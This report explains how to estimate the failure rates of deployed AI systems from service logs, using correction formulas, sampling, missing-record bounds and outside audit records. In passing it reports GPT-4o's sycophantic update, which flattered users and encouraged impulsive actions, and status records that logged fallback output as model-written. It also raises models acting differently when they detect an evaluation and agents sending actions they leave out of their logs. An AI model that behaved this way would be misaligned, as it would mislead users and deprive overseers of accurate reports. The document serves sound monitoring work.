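# What service logs can show about the reliability of deployed AI systems

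## What a service log records and what reliability means

A service log is a deployed system's record of its requests, outputs, actions, errors and incidents. Engineers have long kept logs to find out why a program broke. They also use them to estimate how often a system fails and whether failures are becoming more or less common. Failure rates are harder to estimate for a chatbot or an agent (an AI model that carries out tasks by calling other software) than for a payment server, because many of the AI system's failures look like ordinary answers.

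Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) explain in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* why testing AI systems before release does not replace observing them in use. They wrote it for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) after three workshops in 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Tests mostly take place in controlled settings, which leave out much of the variety of real use. The same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, and may therefore behave differently outside tests. Rao and colleagues distinguish six kinds of monitoring. The two that bear most directly on failure rates are functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended, and operations monitoring, which checks whether the infrastructure delivers a consistent service.

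A case from April 2026 shows the gap. On April 16, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added an instruction to limit the length of answers in its programming tool, Claude Code. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, several weeks of internal testing had shown no regressions, but the instruction hurt the quality of the tool's code. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, which showed a 3% drop on one test, and it withdrew the instruction on April 20.

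### The layers of a log

In practice, a "log" is several records, written by different programs and often kept by different teams. Practitioners at the NIST workshops complained about this fragmentation. The records differ in which failures they can reveal.

The lowest level of a service log records infrastructure events: server errors, restarts, software releases, and which machine handled which request. These records reveal outages, overloads and misrouted traffic. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a bug that, from August 5, 2025, sent some requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. At first it affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased the share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Counting such requests requires a record of where each one went,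 but that record doesn't show whether the answers were good.

Request records come next, with one entry for each call to a model. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes a common format for them in *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*. An entry in this format can hold the model requested, the model that answered, the number of tokens (word fragments) in and out, the reason the model stopped, the type of any error, and an identifier for the conversation. An analyst can use these entries to find timeouts, answers cut off at a length limit, and unannounced changes of model. However, a fluent but wrong answer about a refund ends with a normal stop and no error, just as a correct one does. This is called a silent failure because it produces no error signal anyone can act on.

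Somebody usually has to read the conversation to find silent failures, but the log may not include it. OpenTelemetry advises tools not to capture instructions, user messages or model outputs by default, because they are bulky and often sensitive. Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is also optional, and an operator must turn it on.

The full transcript is therefore a layer of its own. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, divide an agent's log into three parts:

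- the inputs, meaning everything the agent receives before it acts, such as instructions and a list of tools;
- the execution, a loop in which the model reasons, calls a tool, reads the result and continues;
- the outputs, meaning the final answer and any grading of it.

They write about benchmark runs, but the division also applies to deployed agents, although live use seldom comes with an answer key. Transcripts expose failures that a pass-or-fail result hides. The cases they collect include agents that refunded or charged customers more than double the correct amount. They also point out that a programming agent that fails on a syntax error and one that deletes an entire branch of the code both count as "failed", though the second does far more damage. Even a full transcript has gaps. It can show that an agent issued an $80 refund, but checking whether that amount was right requires the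 order record.

A transcript can also include a label such as "pass" or "fail", and OpenTelemetry provides a field for it. The label comes from a checker, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether a logged event is a failure. Checkers make mistakes, so a label is a measurement that can be wrong.

User feedback catches problems that the other layers miss. In August 2025, users complained of worse answers from Claude, but Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline. Anthropic writes that this was partly because the model often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the transcripts less useful. In spring 2026, neither internal use nor evaluations at first reproduced the faults in Claude Code, and Anthropic credits users' reports with leading it to the causes. In both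 episodes, the early complaints were hard to distinguish from ordinary ones. Feedback is also a skewed sample, so the share of users who complain is a poor estimate of the share whom the system failed. One workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy.

Published incident reports, including court rulings, news stories and entries in public databases, are the only records most outsiders see. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) cites *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian tribunal case in which an airline's chatbot had given inaccurate information about bereavement fares. Such a report shows that a kind of failure exists and partly explains how it happened. But published reports are highly selective. Participants in the NIST workshops observed that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage,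 and each database applies its own criteria. A harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never be recorded as an incident.

### Reliability and its vocabulary

The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation for a specified period of time in a specified environment. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, adapt the definition to language models. For them, reliability is the probability of operating without failure over a stated number of future tasks, under a stated pattern of use. If every task fails with the same probability p, and one failure does not make another more likely, the reliability over N tasks is

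R(N) = (1 − p)^N.

If each task independently has a 1% probability of failure, a run of 10 tasks has a 90% chance of finishing without a failure, and a run of 100 tasks has a 37% chance. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict their model to tasks that each start in a fresh session, because memory or tool use can link the outcome of one task to that of the next.

A failure is an event that breaks a stated requirement, and engineers must set that requirement before they count failures. They distinguish failures from faults, which are the defects in a program that cause them. The number of known faults is a poor measure of reliability because some faults cause failures far more often than others. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) cites a classic study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults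 each caused a failure once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures per year of use, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

A demand is one occasion on which the system is asked to do its job. Where it begins and ends is a choice. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) treats one complete input, a single substance, as one demand on a system that looks up chemical hazards. A billing dispute with a support assistant is harder to delimit because it may run over many messages. Zhao starts the demand at a new request and ends it at an adequate answer, a handover to a human, the customer's departure or a preset limit on the exchange.

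Exposure is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred and been recorded. The failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure. Exposure is naturally measured in demands for a system that acts when called on, and in hours or miles for one that runs continuously, such as a driverless car. The choice of unit can considerably change how reliable a system appears. The misrouting bug of August 2025 affected at most 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in any hour, but about 30% of the people who used Claude Code during that period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

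The last term is the operational profile: the kinds of demand a system receives and how often each occurs. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the different kinds, and p₁, p₂ and so on are their failure probabilities, the probability of failure on a randomly chosen demand is

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

The same software can thus be reliable for one group of users and unreliable for another. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 90.9% on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's questions resemble the first set and 20% the second, a weighted average gives 84% correct answers. If the proportions are reversed, it gives 62%.

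An analyst can estimate the share of each kind of demand from a log, but a short log gives only a rough estimate. Tunctürk and colleagues express this uncertainty as a range. If m of M logged demands are of a given kind, the expected share lies between m/(M + s) and (m + s)/(M + s), where s is the weight the analyst gives to prior uncertainty. With s set at 2, 20 demands out of 100 give a range of 19.6% to 21.6%, and 2,000 out of 10,000 narrow it to almost exactly 20%. More data does not help if the kinds are too coarse. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the format of prompts, but not their meaning, moved one model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, so two requests logged under the same heading may carry quite different risks.

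Reliability is easy to confuse with benchmark accuracy, availability and safety. Benchmark accuracy is the proportion of correct answers on a fixed set of questions. It is evidence about future use only if someone can justify a link between the test set and the operational profile. Availability is the share of time in which a service is up and able to respond, so a chatbot that answers every query within a second has excellent availability even if every answer is wrong. Safety is freedom from intolerable harm. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues note that a system can be safe but unreliable if it fails often and always harmlessly, or reliable but unsafe if its rare failures are catastrophic.

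### What a reliability claim needs

Pan and colleagues hold that a claim about reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. "The assistant is 99.8% reliable" supplies none of these. Zhao offers an example that supplies the first two and specifies the evidence required. It concerns a support assistant that answers billing questions:

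- **Failure:** an outcome of severity 3 or higher on a written scale, such as materially wrong billing advice or disclosure of private account information.
- **Conditions:** one billing-dispute conversation, a named version of the service, and customers who match a stated operational profile.
- **Evidence:** enough to put the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of failure below 2.5%. Such a bound comes from a method that, if its assumptions hold, falls below the true rate in only 5% of repetitions.

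The 2.5% is hypothetical, but the form is right, because two assessors could work from it and know whether they disagreed.

Reasonable people will define failure differently. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was invalid, but count it as a success when a system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands over to a human. A shop that bought an assistant to relieve its staff might count that handover as a failure. Either choice is defensible, and each yields a different failure rate from the same log. Analysts have to choose a definition before they count failures, because someone who has already seen the events can pick the definition that makes the system look most reliable.

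Evidence about a system's reliability applies to the configuration that produced it, which includes the model, its instructions, the documents it retrieves, its filters and the routing of requests. Pan and colleagues regard the evidence as valid only while that configuration stays materially the same.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

Companies that test driverless cars in California report disengagements, which Pan and colleagues define as exits from autonomous mode rather than crashes. Their figures for December 2017 to November 2019 show how misleading a count alone can be. The mileage in the last column is calculated from the other two columns.

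| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | Approximate miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | 2.7 million |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | 1.3 million |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | 98,000 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | 190,000 |

Waymo recorded the most takeovers of the four companies because its cars drove much further. It had the fewest per mile, and Zoox's rate was about seven times as high. Even the rate can mislead, because it doesn't count dangerous driving when nobody takes over.

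Public databases of AI incidents record failures but not the amount of use, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. If the number of reported chatbot errors doubles in a year, chatbots may have become worse, twice as many people may be using them, or journalists may have taken more interest. Pan and colleagues therefore use incident narratives to classify causes, not to compute rates. For agents, they want each failure logged with the amount of use (in task-hours or tool calls, for example), the system version, the tools and permissions involved, any human intervention, the severity and the eventual repair.

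### An invented log

A hypothetical online shop runs a support assistant built on a language model. Over 100 days the assistant handles 200,000 conversations, 190,000 of them routine and 10,000 about refunds. The shop replaces the underlying model after day 60, so the old version handles 120,000 of the conversations and the new one handles 80,000.

One conversation is one demand, and a failure is a conversation in which the assistant breaks the shop's written requirements, for instance by misstating the refund policy. The serious failure the shop fears most is the disclosure of another customer's data. A checker flags 400 conversations as failures, some perhaps wrongly, and nobody finds a disclosure. The log stops at day 100, when some failures may still be undiscovered, and it covers only the shop's own customers. If another business builds the same assistant into its own product, the log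 does not record that downstream use.

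## Deciding which logged events were failures

The shop's checker flagged 400 of the 200,000 conversations, but the number of real failures could be higher or lower, depending on how many failures the checker missed and how many conversations it flagged by mistake.

Error messages are little help in identifying failures, because a wrong answer often doesn't produce one. If a shop's assistant tells a customer that refunds are available for 60 days when the limit is 30, the server still logs a success. The mistake can only be found by comparing the answer with the shop's policy, which the server doesn't do.

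### Failures that raise no error

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studies a single personal-assistant system that runs about 40 scheduled jobs, some of which call language models, and sends the results to its owner as chat messages. From April 9 to June 2, 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which part of the system had failed while every automated indicator still showed normal operation. At least 28 times within those incidents, an error signal existed but never reached a person in a usable form. The failures stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days.

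In one incident, a nightly job that looked for themes in the owner's notes hit a malformed character, and its request to a language model failed. The job's logging code wrote the error messages into the same channel as its results, so the next step took them as input. Another model call then turned them into a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened (Hugging Face is a site that hosts AI models). The owner received it as a routine digest. Wu uses the term "fail-plausible" for a system that converts an internal error into fluent, false output in this way.

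Status records can be wrong. In one system, when the model call for a weekly review failed, a fallback routine assembled a report from leftover headings, and the job still recorded that the model had written it. An analyst counting failures from that status file would have counted that run as a success. In the same system, 67 automated checks ran empty code for months, so they always passed.

People found about 70% of the silent failures by reading the output and noticing something odd. The system's 4,286 unit tests found almost none, but this is partly because any problem a test caught never became a silent incident and so never entered the study. Wu's review of the first 15 incidents is better evidence that automated checks mostly find the kinds of failure someone has already seen. The checks in place beforehand would have fully caught none of the 15, while those added afterward would at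 least partly block 13 from recurring.

Wu's figures describe one system, whose owner may read its output more attentively than most people would. Wu and Claude, which helped build and run the system, classified the incidents without independent annotators, and Claude drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The figures omit failures that were still undetected in June, so failures may go unnoticed for longer than reported. The study is good evidence that thousands of checks can miss a failure, but not of how often that happens in other systems.

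### From transcripts to labels

To find silent failures systematically, someone has to turn transcripts into labels. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems*, describe current practice at the UK AI Security Institute and several other organisations. Adapted to the shop's log, the procedure is:

1. Define the failure in terms that a reader can apply to a transcript.
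2. Choose the records to examine. No checker can label a conversation that the log never kept.
3. Run the checker on them.
4. Have people label a random sample of the flagged conversations and a random sample of the unflagged ones, without seeing the checker's verdicts.
5. Compare the two sets of labels to estimate how often the checker errs in each direction.

The definition of a failure needs to cover borderline cases. "Misstates the refund policy", for example, doesn't specify whether the assistant has failed if it corrects itself two messages later. Dubois and colleagues had the same problem when they looked for refusals in cybersecurity tests of AI agents. Some agents refused at first and then did the task, so the researchers put partial refusals in a separate category and used a checker that read whole transcripts. They had first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry",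 but agents also refused in many other words. A language model with a written rubric did much better. Such checkers sometimes report content that is not in the transcript, so Dubois and colleagues advise making the checker cite the passage it relies on.

A rubric can also lack a category for the problems a checker finds. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. A language model judged its conversations on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Across 220 test conversations, the judge wrote 125 notes about suspected bugs, 114 of them about the contents of the cart or the customer's confirmation of the order. The rubric had no category for either, and the judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. None of the notes affected the pass-or-fail verdict, because the software that issued it responded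 only to crashes, missing replies and a few fixed rules. In one batch, all 100 conversations passed, but a human reviewer confirmed 23 defects. In another batch, the automated system caught 2 of 9 recurring problems.

A test program generated these conversations and favoured complicated orders, so the proportions would probably differ with real customers, but the missing headings and the disconnected verdict would still cause trouble. The case also shows that a checker may catch some kinds of failure reliably and miss most cases of others. The judge did best on problems visible in a single reply, such as an answer in the wrong language, and worst on those that require comparing several turns.

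People also make labelling errors. Zhang and colleagues had two annotators read the same 80 conversations without the judge's verdicts. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with only 8 conversations in common. In seven of their eight disagreements, one annotator had missed a genuine defect. They still agreed on 90% of the conversations, because most had no defects. Dubois and colleagues recommend using several raters when a label is a matter of judgement. If people and the checker tend to miss the same failures, even careful human review will make the checker look more accurate than it is.

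Kirgis and colleagues advise running the final test on examples that played no part in refining the rubric, since a checker tuned on a set of examples will tend to do better on them than on new ones. In the refusal study, the checker chose the right one of four categories 99.0% of the time on the validation set. The researchers then noticed that some agents had abandoned their tasks, so they refined the definition to cover this and tested the new version on the same set. Dubois and colleagues say the whole procedure needs repeating whenever the model behind the checker changes.

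### Correcting the count

Two numbers describe a checker's errors. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-failures that it leaves unflagged. Let θ be the true failure rate. Correct flags make up a share of all conversations equal to sensitivity × θ. False flags make up a share equal to (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ). Adding them gives

flagged share = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

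Collecting the terms in θ turns the right-hand side into (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity), so

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula this way. The formula comes from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

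In the shop's log the flagged share is 400 / 200,000, or 0.2%. Suppose that human review puts the checker's sensitivity at 80% and its specificity at 99.9%. The corrected rate is

(0.002 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.799 ≈ 0.125%,

which is about 250 conversations. The checker caught about 200 of these failures and missed 50. The other 200 flags were false. The raw count of 400 was therefore too high, even though the checker missed a fifth of the real failures.

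The result depends heavily on the specificity. The table keeps the 400 flags and the 80% sensitivity, and changes only that figure.

| Specificity | Estimated real failures | Missed by the checker | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 99.95% | 375 | 75 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| 99.8% | 0 | 0 | 400 |

At 99.8% specificity, false flags alone would account for all 400 flags, so the estimate is zero. At any lower specificity, the formula gives a negative number of failures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction to estimate how often pairs of peer-review comments are similar, and sets negative results to zero. A zero obtained this way means only that the checker's mistakes could account for all the flags, so the assistant may still have failed.

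The same study also allows for the fact that sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Its classifier correctly passed 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs, a specificity of 96.8%, and a slightly different 94 pairs could have given a different figure. The researchers therefore recalculated the corrected rate 10,000 times, varying the data and both error rates by as much as chance might, and reported the range that held the middle 95% of the results. The shop would have to do something similar before it quoted "250 failures" to anyone. (How much the number of failures itself varies by chance is a separate source of uncertainty.)

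### Why rare failures are hard to count

Specificity affects the estimated number of failures much more than sensitivity does. By the estimate above, the log holds about 800 sound conversations for every failed one, so wrongly flagging a tiny fraction of the sound ones produces as many flags as all the failures together. Lowering specificity by 0.2 percentage points reduces the estimate from 500 failures to zero. With specificity fixed at 99.9%, lowering sensitivity from 90% to 60% raises the estimate from about 220 failures to about 330.

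Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) face this problem daily at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of what users see. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, they calculate that if 0.1% of views involve a violation and the labeller wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of its flags are false. They therefore tune the labeller mainly to avoid false flags. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* similarly warns that conversations showing signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking are so rare that small differences in measurement can considerably change its estimates of how many there are.

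Measuring specificity precisely enough requires reading many conversations. Among 1,000 sound conversations chosen at random, a checker with 99.9% specificity would wrongly flag about one, and a checker with 99.8% about two. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, yet in the shop's log a specificity of 99.9% implies 250 failures and 99.8% implies none. The shop can instead have people read all 400 flagged conversations. If they confirm 200 as failures, the other 200 were false flags, apart from any mistakes by the reviewers.

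The missed failures are much harder to find. If there are 50 among the 199,600 unflagged conversations, that is about one in 4,000, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged conversations would have only a 22% chance of containing any. Reviewers would estimate that the checker had missed no failures if they found none in the sample, and about 200 if they found one. Both estimates would be far from 50, so the 80% sensitivity is the least reliable number in the calculation.

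Pooling flagged and unflagged conversations without weighting them distorts estimates of the checker's accuracy. If reviewers read the 400 flagged conversations and 400 unflagged ones, they would probably find 200 failures, all of them flagged, and 600 sound conversations, of which the checker had flagged 200. The pooled counts would give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 67%, when the true figures are 80% and 99.9%. The calculation has to weight each unflagged conversation by 499, because it represents that many in the log, while each flagged one represents only itself.

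Reviewers can concentrate on the conversations where failures are most likely if they weight the results correctly. Pinterest uses a risk score to decide which items to sample, and gives each item a weight that offsets its higher or lower chance of selection. This raised the share of violations in its samples 6 to 11 times without biasing the estimate. The shop could read 1,000 of its roughly 10,000 refund conversations and 1,000 of its roughly 190,000 routine ones. A missed failure in the refund sample would then stand for about 10 such failures, and one in the routine sample for about 190. However, when Dobi and colleagues simulated a sample that very strongly favoured risky items, the uncertainty range was almost three times as wide as when the sample favoured them moderately, because a few unlikely picks had very large weights.

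Some checkers are too inaccurate for the formula to give a usable estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity + specificity − 1 is small. With a sensitivity of 20% and a specificity of 95%, for example, this value is 0.15, and an error of one percentage point in the flagged share moves the estimate by almost seven points. The extreme case is the ordering agent that Zhang and colleagues studied, whose automated verdict flagged nothing. A person had confirmed 23 defects, but the formula returned zero or less whatever the specificity, so only human review could supply an estimate.

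The formula also assumes that the checker errs equally often throughout the log, but the shop replaced its model after day 60. If the new model makes subtler or different mistakes, a sensitivity measured on the old model's conversations may be wrong for the new one's. Reviewing a sample from each period is safer.

### User reports and ratings

Users sometimes notice failures that other checks miss. Anthropic's September 2025 postmortem describes three overlapping bugs, one of which sent requests to the wrong servers. At its worst, this bug affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. It was much rarer on other companies' platforms, peaking at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others saw nothing unusual.

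Software changes on August 25 and 26 introduced the other two bugs. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious syntax errors into code. The other, a compiler fault, sometimes removed the most likely next word from the model's options. Anthropic does not report what share of requests either bug affected. The bugs need different checkers. Server records reveal misrouting, and a simple rule, which Anthropic has since added to its deployment tests, can catch stray characters. The compiler fault is harder to catch because the same prompt could succeed on one request and fail on the next, so an engineer who repeated a user's request might get a good answer. The published percentages all count misrouted requests. To count failures in the strict sense, somebody would still have to judge how many of the answers broke a stated requirement.

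Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Testing changes on small groups of users before wide release had not exposed the bugs either. Because the symptoms varied by platform, users' complaints seemed to contradict one another and pointed to no single cause. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change. Persistent reports prompted the investigation that found all three bugs. Anthropic then committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. But in spring 2026, a bug that made Claude Code discard its earlier reasoning got through code review, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. An unrelated display change had suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions built for customers.

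Complaints helped in these cases because users disliked the faulty answers, but ratings mislead when users like a faulty answer. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company approved the update because most offline tests looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and gave more weight to the users' response. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

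User ratings had also helped shape the model, because the update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes this weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy, though it calls this an early assessment and suspects that several changes contributed. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

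The correction formula shows that user ratings can move in the wrong direction. Suppose users give a thumbs-down to 2% of sound answers but to only 1% of flattering, harmful ones. As a checker for harmful answers, the thumbs-down then has a sensitivity of 1% and a specificity of 98%, so sensitivity + specificity − 1 is negative. As harmful answers become more common, the share of thumbs-down ratings falls, and a chart of user satisfaction shows an improvement. Collecting more ratings would only make the wrong trend look more certain. To detect the decline, an analyst would need labels from someone who judges the answers against a written requirement, such as OpenAI's existing rule against sycophancy. After the withdrawal, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block releases over such problems even when user trials looked good.

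## Missing, deleted and coarse records

The corrected estimate of 250 failures in the shop's 200,000 conversations depends on the log holding every conversation in enough detail to judge it. Real logs fall short in four ways, which affect the estimated failure rate differently.

| Defect | Example in the shop | Effect on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The log never recorded the event | The assistant crashes before it saves the conversation | Too low if failures are likelier than successes to go unrecorded, too high if the reverse, otherwise unbiased |
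| Someone deleted or excluded the record | A customer asks the shop to erase a conversation | Either direction, depending on which records go |
| The outcome happened outside the log | The assistant promises a refund that never reaches the customer | Usually too low, because a conversation with no recorded problem counts as a success |
| The record is too coarse | The log marks a conversation as failed but not how | Overall rate unaffected, but no rate for each kind of failure |

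### Missing at random, or missing because of the failure

In a variant of this example, the shop's web server counted 201,000 conversations, but the assistant's log holds only 200,000. If a full disk dropped the other 1,000 regardless of their content, about one of them would have been a failure. The logged figure of 250 failures in 200,000 conversations, or 0.125%, would still be a fair estimate of the failure rate, only slightly less precise.

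Statisticians use "missing at random" for a somewhat looser condition. The chance of losing a record may depend on facts the analyst still has, such as the kind of conversation, but among conversations alike in those facts, it must not depend on whether the conversation failed. The original 200,000 conversations might include 10,000 about refunds, which account for 100 of the 250 failures. If a fault wipes out half the refund records, whatever their outcome, the log is left with about 200 failures in 195,000 conversations, or 0.103%. That is below the true rate of 0.125%, but the shop can correct it. The surviving records show a failure rate of 1% for refund conversations and 0.079% for routine ones, and weighting these by the true shares of 5% and 95% gives 0.125%. This correction works only if the shop knows the true shares from a source other than the damaged log.

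The log can't be repaired this way when the failure itself destroys the record. Suppose the assistant saves each conversation only when it ends. A crash halfway through then leaves no entry in the log, even though the customer got no answer, which breaks the shop's requirements. If crashes explain all 1,000 missing conversations, the assistant failed in 1,250 of 201,000 conversations, a rate of 0.62%. The rate calculated from the log is still 0.125%, a fifth of the true figure. Another 100 days of logging would make that estimate more precise without correcting the error. More crashes could even lower the logged failure rate, if the assistant tends to crash during long disputes that it would have handled badly anyway.

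The surviving records can look exactly the same whether a full disk or a crash removed the others. However, the shop can still put limits on the failure rate if it knows how many conversations are missing. If the log holds n demands with f failures, and m demands are missing, the rate is lowest if none of the missing demands failed and highest if all of them did:

lowest = f / (n + m), highest = (f + m) / (n + m).

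For the shop, these limits are 0.12% and 0.62%. They differ by m / (n + m), the missing share of all demands. Even a small missing share matters when failures are rare. The shop has lost only 0.5% of its conversations, but that is four times the failure rate it is trying to measure. To keep the upper limit below 0.25%, it could lose no more than about 250 records, or one in 800. The limits are worse for the failure the shop fears most, disclosing another customer's data. Nobody found such a disclosure in the log, but any of the 1,000 missing conversations could have contained one.

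Evidence about why records are missing narrows the range. If the shop traces 700 of the missing records to a storage outage that affected all conversations alike, it can expect about one failure among those and apply the two extremes only to the other 300, which lowers the upper limit to 0.27%. The shop would need to check that the outage hadn't also affected the assistant. The range also doesn't account for chance variation or the checker's mistakes, which would widen it.

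### Heartbeat records

These limits depend on knowing how many demands are missing. If a log has no entries for an hour, the assistant may have had no customers, or it may have stopped working. Heartbeat records help to distinguish the two. A component writes them to show that it is running, even when it has nothing else to report.

*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes a coding agent's memory system, which relies on hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts or the user sends a prompt. Each time a hook is invoked, it writes a row, called a heartbeat, to a database before doing its work. A hook that keeps crashing leaves failure rows. If a hook stops running altogether, a check at the start of the next session finds that its rows are missing by comparing the database with the list of hooks that should have run, and raises an alarm.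 The check writes heartbeats too, so the database also shows if the check itself stops running.

From July 2 to August 30, 2026, the system recorded 78,933 hook invocations and 85 failures, a rate of about 0.11%. All but one of the failures came in the first three weeks. In one ten-day period in August, 54 of the 68 prompts required no search of the memory, but each still produced a row. Without those rows, an analyst could not have distinguished a hook that had nothing to do from one that had stopped working.

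Helwig claims only that any failure of the kinds on its list would leave a record, so an absence of failure rows doesn't rule out other kinds of failure. Even this claim has exceptions, because a hook can crash before it writes its row, and the database that stores the rows can fail. A hook that dies in the middle of a session also raises no alarm until the next session starts. Four of the 85 failures stopped without any fix that would explain it, and Helwig calls this luck.

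These results come from one deployment and were reported by its developer, with help from the agent that uses the memory. The last 20 days passed without a failure, but in ten of those days the hooks ran only 2,121 times, about a sixth of their usual daily rate, so there were fewer chances for a failure than in 20 normal days. A heartbeat shows only that a component ran. If a hook retrieves the wrong note and exits normally, that is a silent failure, and its row in the log looks the same as the row for a successful run.

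The shop could log one row when a conversation opens and another when it closes. Counting the opening rows would give the total of 201,000, and an opening row with no matching closing row would indicate a crash or a customer who left.

### Checking the log against a second record

A system that writes its own heartbeats can still leave events out of its log. A stronger test is to compare the log with a record that somebody else keeps. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a firm's agent sends emails on its behalf. Every external email must pass through a mail gateway, which keeps a separate log. The gateway's log lists four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log lists three. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route that its log doesn't cover, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have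 used the same account. The firm would need another record, such as which program connected to the gateway, to tell which of these happened.

The comparison has to run in both directions. Checking the gateway's entries against the agent's log finds actions the agent failed to record, and the reverse check finds records of emails that never went out.

A gap in the records does not by itself prove a failure. In a case discussed in *Auditable Claims*, a firm requires a person to approve certain emails in advance, and an authorisation server stores the approvals. No surviving record contains an approval for one of the emails, but the server's log for that hour was lost in a storage migration. The paper treats compliance for that email as undecidable, because the log may have contained the approval. The lost log is a separate finding about the firm's record-keeping.

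Companies often offer tamper-evident logs as audit trails. In a hash-chained log, each entry includes a short code computed from the entry before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. If an outside party holds a copy of a recent code, the operator also cannot rebuild the whole chain without detection. These methods can reveal changes to logged entries, but not events that were never logged. The proof in *Auditable Claims* compares two histories. In one, an agent sends two emails, both approved. In the other, it also sends a third without approval and doesn't log it. The agent's log is identical in both histories, including its valid signatures, so the log alone cannot justify the conclusion that every email was approved. A single unapproved email in the log is enough to disprove that claim, provided the record of approvals is complete.

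*Auditable Claims* also cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. The hash chain on that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. An outside record works only if it is accurate and no action bypasses it, which an operator can't always guarantee. Some failures leave no outside record. The shop's payment company has a ledger of every refund the assistant issued, including any it didn't log, but nobody outside the shop keeps a record of what the assistant told customers about the refund policy.

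### Deletion, privacy and retention

Operators also delete records or withhold them from the people who analyse failures, often for privacy reasons. Rao and colleagues point out that activity logs may contain personal data that an operator cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also block sharing. If analysts see only consumers' conversations, the failure rate they calculate applies only to consumers' use. The rate for business customers could be higher or lower, and analysts cannot tell which from those logs.

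Other exclusions have a predictable effect. The log makes the assistant look too good if customers who had a bad experience are more likely to ask for deletion, and too bad if the shop discards ordinary conversations after a month but keeps complaints for a year. A filter that removes every conversation containing personal data before analysts see it would also remove any disclosure of another customer's data, so the analysts would find none. The shop should at least count what it excludes, so that it can calculate the same lower and upper limits as for conversations that the log never recorded.

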